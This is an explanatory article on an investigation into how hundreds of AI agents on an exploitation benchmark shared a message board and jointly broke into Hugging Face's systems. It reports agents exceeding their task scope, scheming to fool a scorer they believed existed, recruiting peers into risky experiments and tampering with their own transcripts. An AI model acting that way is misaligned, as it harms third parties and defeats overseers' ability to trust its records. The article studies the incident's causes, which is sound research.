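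The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although estimates could be hours off where clock readings were scarce. The order of events is therefore fairly reliable, which matters because a message can only influence what happens after someone reads it.

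No human could have read all the transcripts in the time available, since many ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search all of them for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping peers or deceiving humans. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches.

The model also picked out the most important messages each agent wrote and read, and scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much the reader then changed what it was doing. The investigators squared these scores in some of their charts, so one reading scored 5 counts as much as 25 readings scored 1.

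This score is the investigation's closest measure of influence between agents, and the investigators describe it as the extent to which messages "caused" agents to act differently. But it compares an agent's behaviour before and after reading a message, not with and without the message. If the agent was about to change course anyway, the message gets a high score for a change it didn't cause. If an encouraging message kept the agent from giving up, it gets a low score because the agent carried on as before. The scores also depend on a model's judgment, which was often unreliable in the tests on smaller teams.

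### Impossible tasks and a check that didn't exist

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires, which they did not intend. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and this led many of them to the shared repository, where they noticed traces of other agents.

The agents then had a reason to keep going, because they held a false belief about scoring. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret piece of data called a flag. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any method other than the intended one, and the published description of ExploitGym led agents to expect the scorer to check this by reading their transcripts. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag,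 because they expected the scorer to disqualify it.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they started several large projects to fool the imagined scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of them. Many agents hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked.

This explanation from the agents' surroundings is persuasive, because most of them would have lost their main stated reason for the attack if they had known how OpenAI scored their runs. But the agents also passed their false belief about the scoring to each other. When a newcomer arrived with the same task as the board's founder, the founder told it that the scorer was strict. The newcomer might have concluded this from the instructions anyway, so it is hard to say how much of its belief came from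 the task and how much from the founder.

### Discoveries, copied habits and a false alarm

The clearest evidence of peer influence is how quickly other agents joined the attack after one made a breakthrough. On the morning of July 11, an agent confirmed that the first way into Hugging Face's systems worked. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. One agent that had been working on a different project reasoned that it should switch because this discovery was more important.

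Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it quickly, although some may have taken part only briefly. Their tasks had not changed that morning, so the tasks alone can't explain why they joined then. Hundreds of agents are also unlikely to have discovered the same method independently within a few hours. Without the shared discovery, most of them probably could not have attacked when they did.

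Other similarities between the agents had less to do with influence. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Later, an agent looked at someone else's mailbox and explicitly decided to copy the idea. The investigators could tell copying from independent invention here because they had the agents' reasoning and a record of what each agent had read. Someone who saw only the board might have thought all three cases were a habit spreading from agent to agent.

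A mistaken forecast provides another test of influence. The agents' computing environments occasionally reset to an earlier state. After two large waves of resets, one agent predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to speed up their plans. No wave came at that time, so the warning is the most likely reason they hurried, although some might have made the same wrong prediction themselves. The agent in the apple game that copied its partner's mistakes is a similar case.

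### What the coordinator's assignments show

The newcomer that had the same task as the founder became the board's best-known coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The investigators estimate that its share fell from close to 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. Agents often passed work on to others, so the investigators also traced assignments through intermediaries. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

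The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. More importantly, an assignment may not have influenced the agent that received it. Many agents were already working on the projects that the coordinator organised, and some may have received instructions to do what they would have done anyway.

The coordinator also had a limited role in the attack itself. Once the attack was under way, it sent some related assignments, hoping that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets. When the agents it sent found no such connection, it seemed to lose interest. Other agents directed most of the attack. The founder was more directly linked to the attack, since its message about a restricted dataset on Hugging Face seems to have started the search for login credentials.

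### Agents that risked their own runs

Some experiments could help the group but were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. The coordinator assigned long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little time left and urged them to volunteer.

One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent was poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent reasoned that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the value to others favoured going ahead. It apparently decided to go ahead, but the investigators did not confirm that it did.

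This is stronger evidence of influence than agents joining a popular project, because the reluctant agent had been moving the other way before the message arrived. It could still have changed its mind on its own, but its reasoning repeated the recruiter's arguments.

Whether this influence helped or harmed depends on whose return we consider. The experiments could benefit the group, and some did reveal information about the scorer. But they were dangerous for the volunteers, several of whom crashed or ended their own runs. The recruiters' main argument was also wrong, because a poisoned agent still had a successful run to lose. OpenAI was not checking how agents had obtained their flags, so a poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting one. Neither the agent nor the recruiter knew this.

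The agent that first proposed one of these experiments eventually prepared to run a version of it on itself. Shortly before submitting the task, it called the experiment off because it decided the likely benefit was too small to justify the risk.

Agents could also restrain each other. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. The veto very probably changed what the first agent did, because that agent had made its decision depend on the reply. The agent that vetoed the plan had itself found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face.

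### The reasons agents gave for joining

Wijk and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive the agents expressed. The researchers did not have time to check the tags in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
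| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Of the reasons agents gave for joining the attack, having an assignment and helping peers refer most directly to other agents. Between 25 and 46 of the 100 agents gave at least one of these reasons, depending on how many gave both. In their summary, the investigators attribute the attack partly to a general inclination to help peers, but only about a fifth of these agents gave helping peers as a reason for joining.

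But the common reasons don't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Agents had wanted information about the scorer for days, so that desire alone can't explain why so many joined during one particular hour. They joined after an agent found a way in and told the others. An agent might record only its goal as the reason for joining, even if a peer's message had made the goal seem achievable.

A chain of thought may also leave out what drove an action. The model may respond to a cue that it never mentions, or give a reason for something it was already going to do. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave both an environmental reason, the impossible task, and a social one, its peers' behaviour. We can't tell from this whether either reason alone would have been enough, or whether the agent would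 have continued without either.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent saw signs that another was uploading malicious datasets and refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. We can't tell from one refusal why this agent acted differently. It may have had a different task, read different messages or reasoned differently by chance.

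### Who is missing from the comparison

The third set of transcripts includes only agents that encountered the board. Tens of thousands of agents ran at about the same time, and most never found the board. The investigation doesn't show how many of them tried something similar on their own, so we can't compare agents exposed to their peers with agents that weren't.

Even that comparison could mislead, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find the board. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 agents have impossible tasks. Half of those 300 find the board, along with 50 of the other 700. Half of the agents with impossible tasks launch an attack, whether or not they have found the board, and none of the others do. Of the 200 agents that found the board, 75 attack (37.5%), compared with 75 of the 800 that didn't (9.4%). Agents that found the board are four times as likely to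 attack, even though the board has no effect.

OpenAI often gave several agents the same task, so researchers could make a fairer comparison between agents that found the board and agents that didn't by matching them on model, task and budget. Some bias would remain, because a more persistent agent is more likely both to find the board and to attack.

The 90% figure is also less informative than it seems, because the 533 agents read the same board and so did not decide independently. Without one discovery or one persuasive message, hundreds of them might have acted differently, so in that sense the incident is a single observation of one large group.

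### A shared model and shared training

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. When friends behave alike because they were already similar, it can be mistaken for a sign that they influenced each other. The same mistake is possible with these agents, which were far more alike than any group of friends.

OpenAI describes this common cause in more detail in its technical report on the incident. It trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During part of this training, agents had access to an earlier unintended message board, which they had begun to build in May. The model may therefore have learned both to look for such boards and to treat messages on them as worth following.

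OpenAI also did something close to an intervention, though not as an experiment. On July 6, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, it replaced the repository and erased all the messages on it. New test runs began the next day. Within about a day, agents had created a new board, and about five hours later another agent created the main one without knowing about the first. The old messages were gone, so they can't have prompted this. The agents' shared training and circumstances were enough for a board to appear. The wipe doesn't show that they would also have been enough for the attack, which relied on discoveries that agents shared later.

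Shared training and peer influence are compatible explanations, because training may have made the agents so responsive to each other. If so, a model without that training might have read the same messages and ignored them.

### Altered records and an unreliable analyst

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain false records of actions because agents tampered with them. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for larger deceptions and found none, but they acknowledge that a successful one might leave no trace. The tampering affected the record of actions and their results, and the investigators found no agents trying to manipulate their chains of thought. The tampering is therefore a bigger problem for establishing what agents did than for establishing what reasons they gave.

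Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, and some agents communicated in places that the investigators' copy of the board did not include. Agents could also post under each other's names, and one did so accidentally, setting off an unwanted response. But the investigators could usually use the transcripts to trace a message to the agent that wrote it.

Wijk and colleagues were more worried about their reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that they could only partly check. It initially left a large amount of data out of one chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This is a particular weakness for attribution, because an analyst that accepts an agent's account too readily will report the agent's stated reason as its real one.

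The results also depended on how the investigators framed the question. One search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it deliberately misled them, though they saw no sign of this.

### OpenAI's account and the terms of access

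OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of agents trying to solve their tasks, and says the agents expected Hugging Face to host relevant models, datasets and solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. In their sample of 100, a model judged that about 60% were primarily trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were primarily looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators consider these motives hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's attempt in order to learn how it had been scored.

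The accounts also divide responsibility differently. OpenAI attributes the main sequence of steps in the break-in to one instance of the research model, while the investigators emphasise the hundreds of agents that joined. They can both be right, because an agent that joined late may have contributed almost nothing, so the number of participants doesn't show how many mattered to the outcome.

OpenAI set the period to be investigated and agreed on the seven questions the investigators could answer. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. The investigators give June 26 as the formal start, though nearly all their transcripts date from July 7 or later.

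The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. It also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

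Critics said online that the investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI controlled its scope, could edit the result and would decide whether to invite the investigators again. Some also objected to the narrow range of dates, the use of a participating model as an analyst and the lack of experiments on the model behind most of the attack. The lack of experiments matters most for deciding who influenced whom.

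### Reruns that could separate the explanations

Researchers could rerun the evaluation with the same model in a closed simulation, where a simulated company takes the place of Hugging Face. They could then change one condition at a time:

| Change | What a large fall in attacks would show |
|---|---|
| Give every agent a solvable task | Impossible tasks helped cause the attack |
| Tell agents truthfully how OpenAI scores their runs | The false belief about scoring helped cause it |
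| Keep the impossible tasks but remove the board | Communication between agents helped cause it |
| Keep the board but block the coordinator's messages | The coordinator helped cause it |

The researchers would also need to combine the changes, because the board might matter only to agents with impossible tasks. Each version would need several groups of agents with separate boards, because if the researchers blocked messages to only some agents on one board, the others could pass the same information on.

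Removing the board would eliminate both practical information and social pressure. To separate their effects, researchers could give isolated agents the technical discovery without telling them that any other agent had used it. If these agents attacked as often as agents on a busy board, the information would be enough to explain the attack. To test the recruiters' influence, researchers could restore an agent to the moment before it received a recruiter's message, then run it many times with the message and many times without it.

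METR had called for this kind of access before the investigation began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed, which would test the effect of shared training.

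The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol alone could show how it responds to a message board, but it made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack.
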